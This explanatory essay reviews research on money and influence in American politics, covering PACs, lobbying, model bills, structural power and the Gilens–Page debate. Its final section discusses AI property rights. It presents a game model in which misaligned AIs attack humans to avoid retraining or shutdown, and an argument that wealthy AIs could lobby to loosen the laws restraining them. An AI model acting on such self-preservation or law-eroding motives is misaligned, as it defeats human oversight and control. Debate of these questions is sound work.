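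The theory predicts that narrow interest groups will never fund both sides of a race and will give mainly to candidates who are almost sure to win. House elections from 1984 to 1990 broadly fit these predictions. Even in races where the winner took 51 per cent of the vote or less, only 7.4 per cent of the money from PACs that supported both parties went to offsetting gifts to opposing candidates. Easy winners received an average of about $182,000 from these PACs, in 2010 dollars, compared with $133,000 for candidates in close races. But PACs that only wanted access to whoever held the seat would also back sure winners, and would not fund their opponents for fear of annoying them.

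Direct evidence of threats is scarce, as Chamon and Kaplan acknowledge. Some comes from the drug industry's negotiations with the Obama administration over health reform in 2009, when the industry was willing to spend $150 million on advertising for the reform. Langtry (2024) reports in *Inside the West Wing* that a Democratic strategist emailed an industry lobbyist to say he had explained the industry's "bright lines" and warned that "the money would go elsewhere" if they were violated. The industry did pay for advertising, so the threat here supplemented the spending.

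### Risk, and the price of a tariff

Companies may also hold back because political spending can bring bad publicity or an investigation. If so, they should give less where they have to disclose it, and more through hidden channels. There is some support for this among individuals. *Political Participation and Civic Courage* (2013) reports a 2011 survey experiment whose results supported the expectation that people are less willing to make small donations if they must provide private information. Companies do use less visible channels, but Bombardini and Trebbi's estimate of 0.05 per cent of revenue already includes several of them, so hidden spending probably doesn't close the gap.

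Another explanation, from research on trade policy, is that politicians care about contributions but far more about the public. The standard model, by the economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, assumes that a government weighs contributions against public welfare, so an industry that wants a tariff has to contribute enough to make up for the harm the tariff does. Goldberg and Maggi (1997), in *Protection for Sale*, fitted this model to American import barriers in 1983 and estimated that the government weighted welfare 50 to 88 times as heavily as contributions. Chamon and Kaplan read the version published in 1999 as implying that policymakers would give up $98 in contributions to avoid $1 of harm.

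At that price, hardly any industry could afford a harmful policy, and the few that got one should have paid enormous sums. The sugar programme again doesn't fit the estimates. It cost American consumers about $2 billion in 1998 and gave producers about $1 billion, a net loss of roughly $1 billion. By the lowest of these estimates, the industry would have had to contribute about $50 billion a year. In *Protection for Sale or Surge Protection?*, Imai, Katayama and Krishna (2006) simulated a simpler world in which organised industries get protection when imports surge. The standard method still produced estimates consistent with the Grossman–Helpman model, so the high weight on welfare may be a poor measure of what politicians would do for money.

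### Spending since 2010

The growth of election spending since Citizens United has weakened the argument that political giving is a form of consumption more than the puzzle of why there is so little money in politics. The $3 billion raised for the 2000 elections was about 0.03 per cent of GDP, while the $15.9 billion that OpenSecrets estimated for 2024 was about 0.05 per cent. If giving rose in step with income, that share should have stayed flat. The claim that small donors supply the marginal dollar is also hard to maintain, because 40 donors had given about a quarter of the money in the 2026 midterms by mid-October.

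The sums are still tiny compared with government spending. Federal campaigns and lobbying together cost roughly $25 billion over 2023 and 2024, about 0.2 per cent of federal spending in those years and close to the share around 2000. Even the largest donor of 2026 gave well under 1 per cent of his fortune.

After the courts lifted legal limits on corporate election spending, companies spent less than the investment view would predict. If the limits had been keeping them from very profitable spending, they should have spent heavily, but Public Citizen counted only $461 million in corporate election spending for 2024. People who think political money buys little can reasonably cite this figure, but it is also consistent with Chamon and Kaplan's theory, because a large company that may spend without limit can make bigger threats and so might need to spend less. They predicted that the ruling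 would increase interest groups' influence, with an uncertain effect on the groups' spending. Testing the prediction about influence would require evidence on whether legislators changed their votes after 2010 in places where outside groups could suddenly threaten to spend much more against them.

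## The view that money buys access and wins out of public sight

Many political scientists accept that contributions rarely change votes but still think money has considerable influence on the law. Before Congress votes on a bill, someone has to propose it, write it and get a committee to take it up, often over several years, and the news rarely covers this work. On this view, money buys a hearing, help with the work and the ability to keep trying, which matter most on subjects that few voters follow.

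If this is right, researchers who study recorded votes are looking at the stage where money has the least effect. The view also fits the case of universities that won earmarks through a friendly committee member, since few voters follow earmarks. It implies that the rate at which money converts into power varies too much between issues for an overall average to be much use.

### Lobbyists as extra staff

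Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which would waste their clients' money if their job were to buy votes or change minds. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, point out two other facts that are hard to explain if money is traded for votes. The median PAC contribution is well under $1,000, and legislators regularly give time to groups with no campaign money to offer, including think tanks.

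One explanation of lobbying is that lobbyists mostly act as extra staff for their allies. Influencing a bill takes work, and a legislator cares about more issues than her office has time for. A lobbyist knows a few issues well and can give her an analysis of a proposal, a count of likely votes, the text of an amendment or a speech. His help lets her do more to advance her goals without changing them.

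An invented example shows why a lobbyist helps his strongest allies. Suppose a senator's office has 100 hours to spend and puts 10 of them into drug patents. A lobbyist then does 10 hours of patent work for the office. If the senator still gives patents a tenth of the total, her staff will move nine of their own hours to other issues, and patents will get 11 hours, a gain of one. For a colleague who also has 100 hours but spends half of them on patents, the same help would add five hours of patent work.

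The lobbyist does better still by offering an hour of work for every hour the office spends on patents. Even if the senator reassigns no staff, that work now gets 20 hours, and she has a reason to move staff to patents because each hour they spend there achieves twice as much. Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying resembles this matching offer, since only the legislator can introduce an amendment or call on a colleague.

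Hall and Deardorff's theory implies that lobbyists will ignore opponents, because nobody can take staff away from an opponent's office. It also implies that they will rarely approach undecided members, who might waste the help, and will concentrate on committee and party leaders, who can speed up, delay or kill a bill with relatively little effort. Hall and Deardorff accept that lobbyists sometimes try to persuade legislators, but think the conditions for it are uncommon.

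Helping a legislator pursue goals she already holds does not look like corruption. But she has more goals than time, and which ones she works on depends partly on who can afford to send lobbyists to help. A drug company can do that more easily than the people who take its drugs. This influence would not show up in votes, since an ally votes the same way with or without a lobbyist.

### Who gets the meeting

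A lobbyist has to get into a legislator's office before he can help. According to *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, access is valuable mainly because it opens the way to the drafting of bills and to markup, where a committee amends them. Donors seem to get more meetings, but this may be because legislators prefer to meet people who agree with them, and those people are also more likely to donate.

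*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) reports an experiment designed to separate the two explanations. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal organisation with about 3.5 million members, was seeking co-sponsors for a bill to ban a chemical. It approached 191 representatives in the House, all from one party, who had not yet signed on. In each district, it found about a dozen of its members who had donated to political campaigns and were willing to attend a meeting, then emailed the representative's office to request one.

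The experiment sorted similar offices into groups of three and randomly picked one from each group. Emails to those 64 offices described the visitors as "local campaign donors", while emails to the other 127 called them "local constituents". The requests were otherwise identical, and CREDO's staff followed a script in later exchanges. The table gives the share of offices that offered a meeting with someone of at least the stated rank.

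| Rank of the person offered | "Constituents" | "Donors" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Legislative director, deputy chief of staff or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Legislative assistant, district director or above | 30.7% | 37.5% |
| Anyone | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The word "donors" made little difference to whether an office granted a meeting, and chance could easily explain the five-point gap in the last row. But it made offices much more likely to offer a senior official. Of the 64 offices told they would meet donors, 12 did so, compared with 7 of the 127 told they would meet constituents. The counts are small, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but if the label had no effect, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time.

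The emails mentioned no amounts and no donations to the representative, so the experiment can't show how much a donor must give to get a meeting. It also can't show why offices favoured donors. They may have hoped for a contribution, or assumed that donors knew more or cared more about the issue. Kalla and Broockman expect a larger effect for wealthy donors who give directly to a legislator. That seems likely, although Chin, Bond and Geva (2000) found no advantage for PACs in an earlier experiment with congressional staff.

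The meetings may also have achieved nothing. Nine representatives co-sponsored the bill during the study, at the same rate in both groups, and the bill never came to a vote. Other field experiments have examined whether lobbying changes votes.

### What clients pay lobbyists for

A company might hire a former Senate aide because she understands tax law or because the senator will take her call. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates these two reasons by tracking former aides' revenue after their old boss left the Senate. The aides keep their expertise when the senator leaves, so a fall in their revenue should measure what the connection was worth.

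When a senator left office, revenue from the contracts that a former aide worked on as a lobbyist fell by 24 per cent, or about $182,000 a year at the median. Revenue had not been falling beforehand. It dropped within six months of the departure and was still about 20 per cent down three years later. The loss was 36 per cent for senators who had served on the Finance Committee and 31 per cent for those on Appropriations. Lobbyists who had worked for House members on Ways and Means, which writes tax bills, lost 35 per cent. Those whose former bosses sat on none of the main money committees had no detectable loss.

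Only 88 lobbyists in the data lost a senator, but the pattern is hard to explain by anything except connections. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern does not show that clients got their money's worth. They also think it counts against theories in which lobbyists sell only expertise, among which they include the subsidy theory. But a senator is more likely to let a trusted former aide than a stranger draft her amendment, so connections may allow a lobbyist to offer the subsidy.

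Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know*, found that both connections and expertise play a role in lobbying. They identified about 37,000 lobbyists active between 1999 and 2008, inferred their connections from their campaign contributions, and counted those who worked on a narrow range of issues as experts. When a legislator moved from a health committee to a defence committee, the lobbyists connected to her became more likely to work on defence, whereas lobbyists who sold only knowledge of health policy would have stayed with health.

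Expertise still mattered. Politicians mostly kept in touch with lobbyists from their own party, but they crossed party lines more often for specialists, presumably because they wanted information from people who did not share their bias. Connected lobbyists and specialists both earned more than others, though the premium for connections was more consistent. Lobbyists tied to a party earned more when it held power. Specialists did not earn more when lobbying on their issue increased, because generalists took the extra work.

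This is convenient for people with money, who can buy connections instead of building them from nothing. But a connection loses its value when the politician leaves office, so a client who wants lasting influence has to keep buying new ones.

### Private drafts that become law

Lobbyists' help with drafting is sometimes visible in the text. Bertrand and colleagues cite press reports that lobbyists for the biotechnology company Genentech wrote all or part of the statements that more than a dozen House members made on health reform in 2009. They also cite reports that lobbyists for large banks first suggested a key provision of a housing bill in 2008.

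In 2013 The New York Times reported that Citigroup's recommendations appeared in more than 70 of the 85 lines of a House bill to relax a rule on derivatives trading. The rule required banks to move some of that trading out of the units that hold insured deposits. The House passed the bill that year, but the Senate did not take it up. In December 2014 congressional leaders put the provision into a spending bill that Congress had to pass to keep the government open, and it became law. Senator Elizabeth Warren publicly attacked the provision in the final days, but opponents could no longer defeat it without defeating the whole spending bill.

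The largest counts of copied bills come from state legislatures. Organisations such as the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings together companies and mostly conservative legislators, write model bills for states to adopt. In *Copy, Paste, Legislate* (2019), USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity used software to compare model bills with nearly a million bills introduced over eight years. At least 10,000 were copied almost entirely from model bills, and more than 2,100 of those became law.

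The copied bills made up about 1 per cent of all the bills, and roughly one in five of them passed. The count leaves out drafts that lobbyists never publish, but it also includes model bills from advocacy groups with no commercial interest. Some copied bills may have passed because legislators already wanted them. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez (2014) found that state legislators relied more on ALEC's model bills where they had less time and staff of their own, as the subsidy theory predicts.

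### Quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business usually wins when the public isn't paying attention. He compared the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers wanted different rules in different countries, and they mostly got them, whichever parties were in government.

Voters do not follow takeover law, so a politician gains nothing by opposing the managers. The managers also know more about it than officials or reporters, and governments often leave the drafting to committees that business people dominate. When salience (how much attention the public pays to an issue) rises, as it did with executive pay, politicians can win votes by opposing business, and expertise matters less. Very little of this advantage depends on campaign money. If Culpepper is right, this is another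 reason firms spend so little on politics.

Public attention is usually lowest after a law has passed, when agencies write the detailed rules. Groll and O'Halloran (2025) argue in *Delegation and Lobbying* that an agency short of expertise or resources depends on the industry it regulates for advice, and may in effect let that industry write the rules. Lobbyists can also try to influence an agency through Congress. Hall and Miler describe them as subsidising legislators who contest an agency's decisions, which takes a lot of effort and brings a legislator little reward.

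Groll and O'Halloran also model how an industry might win a weaker rule with no visible lobbying. An agency proposes a rule, and the industry tries to weaken it with analyses, testimony and threats to sue. Suppose the industry wants a strictness of 0 and the agency wants 10. If Congress has left the agency enough discretion, the final strictness is 10 − β/2α, where α is how costly lobbying is for the industry and β is how much lobbying hurts the agency.

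With α at 0.5, an agency that doesn't mind the pressure (β = 0) gets the 10 it wants by proposing a stricter rule and letting the industry lobby it down. If β is 4, the rule ends up at 6. If β is 10, the agency proposes no regulation and the industry has no need to lobby. The industry therefore lobbies least where it has the most influence. This result is purely theoretical, but it is a reason not to judge an industry's influence over an agency by how much the industry spends on lobbying.

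People who hold the conditional view expect money to have much more influence over an obscure exemption or accounting rule than over a famous bill. The Trans-Pacific Partnership fits this pattern, since the companies that lobbied for it lost once trade became a main theme of a presidential election. But the prediction is hard to test because researchers are much less likely to notice victories that get little public attention.

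### Blocking and passing

The best evidence on ordinary lobbying fights is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) by Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry, Marie Hojnacki and colleagues. They asked a sample of Washington lobbyists what they were working on and followed the resulting 98 issues for four years. Policy did not change on about 60 per cent of them. The resources of the competing sides explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure.

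This finding challenges the view that money reliably buys laws. Part of the explanation is that rich and poor groups often ended up on the same side. Baumgartner and colleagues also point out that existing policy already reflects earlier contests. If wealthy interests won those, they can now win by keeping things as they are, and comparing the two sides' resources in a current dispute would miss most of their advantage.

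American lawmaking also favours people who want to keep the law as it is. Suppose a bill has to clear a committee and a floor vote in each chamber and then the president, with a 70 per cent chance at each of the five stages. Its overall chance is about 17 per cent. A lobbyist who wins over one committee chair completely can raise that to 24 per cent for a supporter of the bill or cut it to zero for an opponent, so the same influence moves the bill's chances more than twice as far when it is used to block the bill.

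On this view, money should be better at blocking laws than at passing them, and groups that want a new law should need patience more than a large budget in any one year. If a proposal has a 10 per cent chance of passing in each two-year Congress, a group that can pay its lobbyists for five Congresses instead of one raises its chance of winning at least once from 10 to 41 per cent.

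## The view that law follows wealth even when little is spent

Governments need wealthy people to invest and pay taxes, so they may avoid laws that those people dislike even without a donation or a visit from a lobbyist. Researchers call this structural power. It differs from the views described so far, in which people gain influence by spending money or threatening to spend it. A separate, statistical claim is that American policy follows the wishes of people with high incomes much more closely than everyone else's, whatever the reason.

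### Governments that need investors

Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has a "privileged position" in any market economy. Private owners decide how much to invest, where to build and how many people to hire. Voters blame the government when these decisions leave them without work. Because a government can't order owners to invest, it has to make investment attractive, so officials pay attention to what business wants even when business has not asked for anything.

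If Lindblom is right, the Tullock puzzle has a simple answer, because firms have no reason to buy what officials would give them anyway. Structural power also avoids the free-rider problem. An owner who cancels a factory because a new tax makes it unprofitable is acting only in her own interest, but if many owners do the same, they put as much pressure on the government as an organised campaign would.

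Sometimes a single company is large enough to have this effect. In 2017 Amazon invited cities to compete for its second headquarters and received 238 proposals. New York offered about $3 billion in tax breaks and grants. Amazon's bargaining power came from its plan to spend money on offices and staff, which no record of political spending would include. But its power had limits, and Amazon dropped the New York site in 2019 after local politicians attacked the deal.

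Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein examined this argument with a formal model in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (1988). In their model, a government can redistribute a great deal without reducing investment if it taxes only the profits that owners consume. Suppose an owner has $100 of profit, which she can consume now or invest for a year at 10 per cent. With no tax, she can consume $100 now or $110 next year. With a 50 per cent tax on her consumption, she can consume $50 now or $55 next year. Waiting brings her 10 per cent more in both cases, so the tax gives her no reason to invest less.

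The result changes if the owner expects a tax that has not yet taken effect. If she can consume $100 tax-free today but only $55 next year, she will stop investing. Przeworski and Wallerstein concluded that governments depend structurally on capital while owners are anticipating a policy, but not once it is in place. A government that wants to tax wealth is therefore most vulnerable to a fall in investment between winning an election and passing the law. It also has to be able to collect the tax, which is harder when owners can move their money or themselves abroad.

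After the Socialist François Mitterrand won the French presidency in 1981 on a promise of nationalisation and redistribution, money left the country. The government devalued the franc three times, and in 1983 it turned to austerity. Investors were only partly responsible, since Mitterrand's early spending had also drawn in imports and weakened the currency.

Structural power is hard to test, because a government that avoids a wealth tax out of fear of investors looks the same as one that never wanted the tax. But researchers can check whether governments redistributed less as inequality rose and capital became more mobile. *The Political Representation of Economic Interests* finds that they did not. Fiscal policy largely reflected the interests of the middle class, whose power over it stayed stable, and global capital did not appear to constrain governments more than before. This is evidence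 against a growing constraint, but a constant one could still exist. Any constraint could also tighten if governments came to depend on fewer sources of revenue, and some writers expect them to depend on AI systems.

Jeffrey Winters argues in *Oligarchy* (2011) that very rich people share an interest in wealth defence, meaning protecting their property from seizure and their income from taxation. In the United States the courts and police already protect property, so the rich concentrate on taxes. They employ lawyers, accountants and lobbyists, whom Winters calls the income defence industry, to find ways of paying less and to keep those ways legal. Voters can therefore win a higher statutory tax rate while the richest people go on paying a lower one. Most of the cost of this work is professional fees, which campaign and lobbying disclosures do not cover.

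### Whose preferences become policy

Most of the debate about the statistical claim concerns one article, *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014), which compares what Americans at different incomes wanted with what the federal government did. It uses 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favoured or opposed a specific change in national policy. Gilens and his assistants searched news reports and government records to see whether each change happened within four years.

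The surveys recorded income in different brackets, so Gilens fitted a curve to each question showing how support varied with income. He used the curve to estimate support at the 50th percentile, representing average citizens, and at the 90th, representing economic elites. A household at the 90th percentile had an income of about $146,000 in 2012, far less than a billionaire's. But Gilens and Page point to another survey in which the top 2 per cent agreed much more closely with the top 10 per cent than with the average respondent, although only 76 people in that survey belonged to the top 2 per cent.

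To measure organised interests, they listed groups with a reputation for power and the industries that spent most on lobbying, then counted how many were for and against each proposal. They used the logarithm of each side's count, so the second group on a side added more than the eleventh.

A regression then estimated how the chance of a policy change varied with each set of preferences. Each coefficient below is the estimated change in that chance from the lowest value of a measure to the highest, so 0.76 means 76 percentage points.

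| Whose position | Coefficient on its own | Coefficient with all three included |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Economic elites | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The opinion of average citizens predicts policy quite well on its own, but its coefficient falls almost to zero once the regression includes the views of elites and interest groups. With average citizens and interest groups held neutral, a proposal had an 18 per cent chance of becoming policy if a fifth of affluent people supported it, and a 45 per cent chance if four-fifths did. With affluent people and interest groups held neutral, the chance stayed at about 30 per cent however many average citizens supported the proposal.

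The three measures together explained only 7.4 per cent of the variation in outcomes. Gilens and Page think better measures of elites and interest groups would explain more. Much of the remaining variation may reflect how hard it is to change anything in Washington, since even proposals with strong support from both affluent people and interest groups succeeded only 56 per cent of the time. Bashir (2015) adds that 23 per cent of the proposals that neither rich nor middle-income people favoured still became policy.

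### When the rich and the middle disagree

Gilens and Page also wrote that when a majority disagrees with economic elites or organised interests, it generally loses. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When do the Rich Win?*, tested this claim on the same data. Majorities of the middle class and the rich took the same side on 1,594 of the 1,779 proposals, or about 90 per cent. On the other 185, the rich got their way 98 times and the middle class 87 times, a gap that chance could easily explain.

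The rich did somewhat better at getting new policies. When they favoured a change that the middle opposed, it went through 37 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent when the positions were reversed. Proposals that only the poor favoured succeeded 19 per cent of the time, less often than proposals that no group favoured, though only 70 proposals had the support of the poor alone.

Wins for the rich were not always conservative. Most affluent people supported access to the abortion pill RU-486, most middle-income people opposed it, and the government allowed it. Of the disagreements that Branham and colleagues classified as economic or social, 35 concerned the budget, taxes or the economy, and the rich won 20 of those. That is a very small sample for judging whether the rich get their way on economic policy.

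These results and the regression seem to conflict because they use different information. Branham and colleagues counted which side won when the groups disagreed, while Gilens and Page also used the level of support in each group, even where both majorities agreed. Among proposals that both groups favoured, 44 per cent succeeded when support was higher among the rich, and 35 per cent when it was higher among the middle. If this difference reflects influence, affluent people seem to affect which popular proposals are adopted more than they override the majority.

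Peter Enns, a political scientist at Cornell, uses the term "coincidental representation" for the usual situation, in which a government that listened only to the rich would still give middle-income people most of what they wanted. He found that this held even for the 18 per cent of questions on which the two groups' support differed by more than 10 percentage points, because proposals that were relatively popular with one group tended to be relatively popular with the other.

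Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, replied that getting a policy because richer people happen to want it too is not the same as having influence. He calculated that the affluent were twice as likely to get the policies they strongly favoured. Enns (2015), in *Reconsidering the Middle*, answered that this comparison used only 5.1 per cent of the data. He estimated that equal treatment would have changed about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004.

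Twenty outcomes in more than two decades is not many, but a major tax law and a minor regulation each count as one, so the total is a poor measure of how much was at stake. Gilens's distinction also matters to whether wealth could prevail against a majority, because people who get what they want by coincidence lose it when their interests differ from those of the rich.

### Separating two groups that want the same things

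The two groups agree so often that their separate influence is hard to estimate. Suppose Congress considers 100 proposals, and the rich and the middle take the same side on 90 of them. Congress would act the same way on those 90 whichever group it followed, so only the other ten can help show which group it favours. If the rich win six of the ten, Congress may favour them, but they would win six or more 38 per cent of the time if Congress decided by coin toss.

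A regression can use some information from the strength of support on the other 90, but it has a similar problem. If two predictors have a correlation of *r*, the standard error of each coefficient, which measures its uncertainty, is 1/√(1 − *r*²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. In the raw survey data, the preferences of the rich and the middle have a correlation of 0.94, which makes the standard errors nearly three times as large. The 1,779 questions therefore distinguish the two groups only about as well as 207 questions would if their preferences were uncorrelated.

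Gilens and Page used a lower correlation of 0.78 because they think measurement error produces part of the agreement. Both groups answered the same surveys, so a leading question or an unusual sample would push both figures in the same direction. By comparing similar questions from the same year, they estimated that shared errors accounted for 17 per cent of the measured correlation. At 0.78, the standard errors are only 1.6 times as large as they would be if the two groups' preferences were uncorrelated, and the 1,779 questions provide about as much information as 700 would in that case.

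Bashir tested the method on artificial data in which average citizens had a true coefficient of about 0.4. In more than 20 per cent of trials, the estimate was essentially zero. Gilens replied that correlated predictors make estimates less certain but do not bias them, and that the published standard error of 0.08 already reflected the extra uncertainty. He also criticised the simulation itself, and he appears to be right. He found that it discarded about 95 per cent of the artificial data sets and mostly kept those in which average citizens happened to look weak. Without that filter, and with a related change to how the simulation coded outcomes, the share of near-zero estimates fell below 1 per cent.

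The correction for shared errors is more open to doubt. Bashir notes that an ordinary regression without it gives implausible coefficients for the two groups, so the main result depends on getting the correction right. Branham and colleagues are not sure the correction is appropriate, since the rich and the middle class may agree as often as the surveys suggest.

Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, attributes the finding that policy ignores low- and middle-income citizens to a choice of method, and argues that the data cannot support headlines such as "Rich people rule!" Andrew Gelman (2026), a statistician at Columbia, objected in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens”?* that rich people do seem to rule, and that readers probably took such headlines as relative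 statements. Gelman agreed that other voters have influence, citing Andrew Cuomo, who lost the New York mayoral election despite his wealthy backers. The claim that the affluent have more influence than others is much easier to defend than the claim that others have none.

### Whether money is the channel

Even if policy does respond more to the affluent, their money need not be the reason. A household on $146,000 is unlikely to give politicians enough to change their minds. It is more likely than a poorer household to vote, and politicians have good reason to pay attention to voters. Members of Congress earn $174,000 a year, so a proposal that appeals to people at the 90th percentile may appeal to legislators for the same reasons. Politicians could even be influencing the affluent, if affluent people follow politics more closely and pick up their opinions from party leaders.

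Party control is another explanation, since affluent voters whose party wins an election can get the policies they like without spending money to influence them. Enns found that between 1999 and 2004, when Republicans held most of the power in Washington, policy followed the preferences of strong Republicans closely and those of strong Democrats hardly at all. Because Gilens and Page's model does not measure what each party's leaders wanted, Grossmann and Isaac (2022) added the positions of party leaders and advocacy groups to the data in *Political Parties and Interest Groups in Unequal Public Influence on Policy Adoption*.

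Mathisen, Schakel and colleagues applied Gilens's approach to Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, and found that policy there also followed the preferences of the affluent more closely than those of poorer citizens. Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer drew the same conclusion from German data in *Not Just Money* (2021). Private money plays a much smaller part in elections in these countries than in the United States. Large campaign donations are evidently not necessary for this kind of inequality, though they could still add to it in the United States.

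Lobbying does not explain the result for affluent individuals either. The regression controls for the positions of interest groups, and affluent people's preferences had almost no correlation with those of business groups. Affluent people tended to want less government spending on nearly everything, while drug companies, defence contractors and farm organisations lobbied for more spending on themselves.

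Money is a more plausible channel for the influence of interest groups. Business groups together had nearly twice as much estimated influence as membership groups such as unions and the AARP, which represents older Americans. An individual business group had about as much influence as an individual membership group, but about twice as many business groups took part in each issue. That difference in numbers mainly explains the business advantage, and keeping each organisation working in Washington costs money.

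The data probably miss many of the cases where money matters most. Pollsters ask about subjects the public has heard of, so the 1,779 questions include few of the narrow tax breaks and subsidies that one or two companies might seek.

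## Opposing views on wealth held by AI systems

American law treats an AI system as the property of whoever made it, so the system can't own anything. Several writers on AI safety want to change that, because they think AI systems with something to lose would have less reason to turn against people. Critics answer that wealth would also give AI systems a lawful way to change the rules that restrain them, through the lobbying and campaign spending that companies and rich people already use. Both sides are discussing future systems that pursue their own goals over long periods, and both rely mostly on theory and historical analogy.

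### Trade as an alternative to conflict

The most detailed proposal is by a law professor and a philosopher, Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They consider AI systems of roughly human ability whose goals differ from those of their makers. A company that owns such a system will want to retrain it or shut it down, and a system that foresees this will want to stop the company. Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a game in which humans and AIs can each ignore the other side or attack it, which means trying to disempower it permanently.

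| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans ignore | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. Attacking yields more whatever the other side does, 5,000 rather than 3,000 against a peaceful opponent and 1,000 rather than nothing against an aggressor. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each. Threats of punishment don't help, because the AI already expects people to shut it down.

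Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. In their game model of conflict between humans and AI systems, these rights let the two sides make small, repeatable deals, such as trading computing time for a vaccine design. Each deal is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 deals each has earned more than the 5,000 it would get from a successful attack, and an attack would end the trading. Courts can enforce deals of this size, but they could not enforce a promise by either side not to destroy the other, because the courts might not survive a breach.

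This calculation leaves out discounting, the preference for a payoff now over the same payoff later. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just require more deals, but this holds only if the discount is small. If each deal is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, an endless series is worth 3/*d*, which exceeds 5,000 only when *d* is below 0.06 per cent. That limit equals a discount of about 20 per cent a year with one deal a day, but only 0.7 per cent a year with one deal a month. An AI that expected people to revoke its rights within a few years would discount later deals heavily, and might still attack.

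The argument also holds only if human work stays useful to AIs that do every job better. Salib and Goldstein compare this to a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and pays an accountant $300 for a tax return. She could do the return herself in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in billing. An AI that was short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers for the same reason. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that if it were short of energy, which people also need, it would do better to take the energy and let them starve.

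### Property as a shared convention

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that if many different AI systems owned property, each would have a reason to leave human property alone, even if people did no work and lived entirely off their investments. He sees the same reason at work in Alaska, which holds about $1 trillion in wealth. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights. He thinks the main reason they don't is that every other owner in the country would then fear being next, and would stop working and investing. In his view, secure property is a focal point, a rule that people follow because they expect everyone else to follow it.

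Assadi identifies three cases in which this might fail. One AI system might become so powerful that it no longer had to consider other owners. AIs might coordinate so well that they no longer needed the convention. Or they might agree on a new convention that protected only AIs. He considers all three unlikely if AI systems join the economy gradually, and he puts the chance of very rapid self-improvement through software alone at 5 to 10 per cent. He also expects that giving AIs property rights would change what companies build. An AI that owned its wages would have to choose to repay its training costs, so companies would need to make AIs that wanted to.

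The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that people should care more about sharing a legal system with robots than about sharing values with them. Other supporters of this view add that people will depend more on the law as their labour loses value, because shares, pensions and state payments exist only through law. They compare the future relationship between AI systems and humans to the one between American workers and pensioners. A worker on a six-figure salary pays roughly a fifth of it to older people, mostly because paying is easier than evading or emigrating. But pensioners also vote in large numbers, and workers expect to become pensioners themselves, whereas no AI will become human.

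### What the proposals allow in politics

These writers say little about political spending, and Assadi does not discuss voting, donating or lobbying by AIs. Salib and Goldstein call political rights "probably superfluous" in their introduction, but they reach no firm view in their fuller discussion of voting, free speech and campaign contributions. If politics mainly moves money between groups, people would lose about as much from political rights for AIs as AIs gained, and would be tempted to withdraw those rights. But without them, AIs might see a later government tax their property until it was worthless. Salib and Goldstein reply that foreign companies and non-citizens keep their property without full political rights, because very heavy taxes would destroy the trade that makes those owners useful.

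Salib and Goldstein are clearer about duties. A court can fine an AI that owns something, so the law could forbid it to invest in political influence or weapons. The fine would depend on how much the breach helped the AI move beyond anyone's control. *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* (2024), a shorter version of their argument, includes influence campaigns among the activities the law could prohibit. They therefore accept that political spending by AIs could be dangerous and rely on legislation to prevent it, though that legislation might be one of the first things a wealthy AI would want to change.

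Their main precedent for AI rights is the corporation. This is awkward because American companies can make contracts and own property, but the courts also let them spend without limit on elections and ballot measures. Salib has argued elsewhere that the First Amendment does not protect what AI systems write. If judges agreed, legislators could more easily grant AI systems property rights while denying them the right to spend on politics.

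Some supporters would go further and eventually give capable AI systems much the same legal freedoms as adult humans. They accept that people might lose most of their relative wealth and influence, as long as this happens peacefully. They compare this to European landowners, who lost their dominance during the Industrial Revolution, though many stayed rich. In Britain, part of that loss came through ordinary tax law, as Parliament raised the top rate on inherited estates from 8 per cent in 1894 to 80 per cent by 1949. These supporters would not call it peaceful if AIs subverted law and politics so completely that people lost all their rights. But a long series of legal changes could leave people much worse off without taking away all their rights.

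### A lawful route to different laws

The main objection to AI-held wealth does not assume that any AI breaks the law. It has four steps:

1. An AI system earns money lawfully, by selling its work or investing.
2. It spends some of the money on lawful lobbying, election advertising or litigation.
3. The law changes to permit something it used to forbid, such as owning more computing power.
4. The system uses its new freedom to earn more, and has more to spend on the next change.

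If AI systems can use their wealth to change the law in their favor, requiring them to obey it restrains them less with each change. An AI that obeys the law only because doing so benefits it also has a reason to change the law whenever that would benefit it more.

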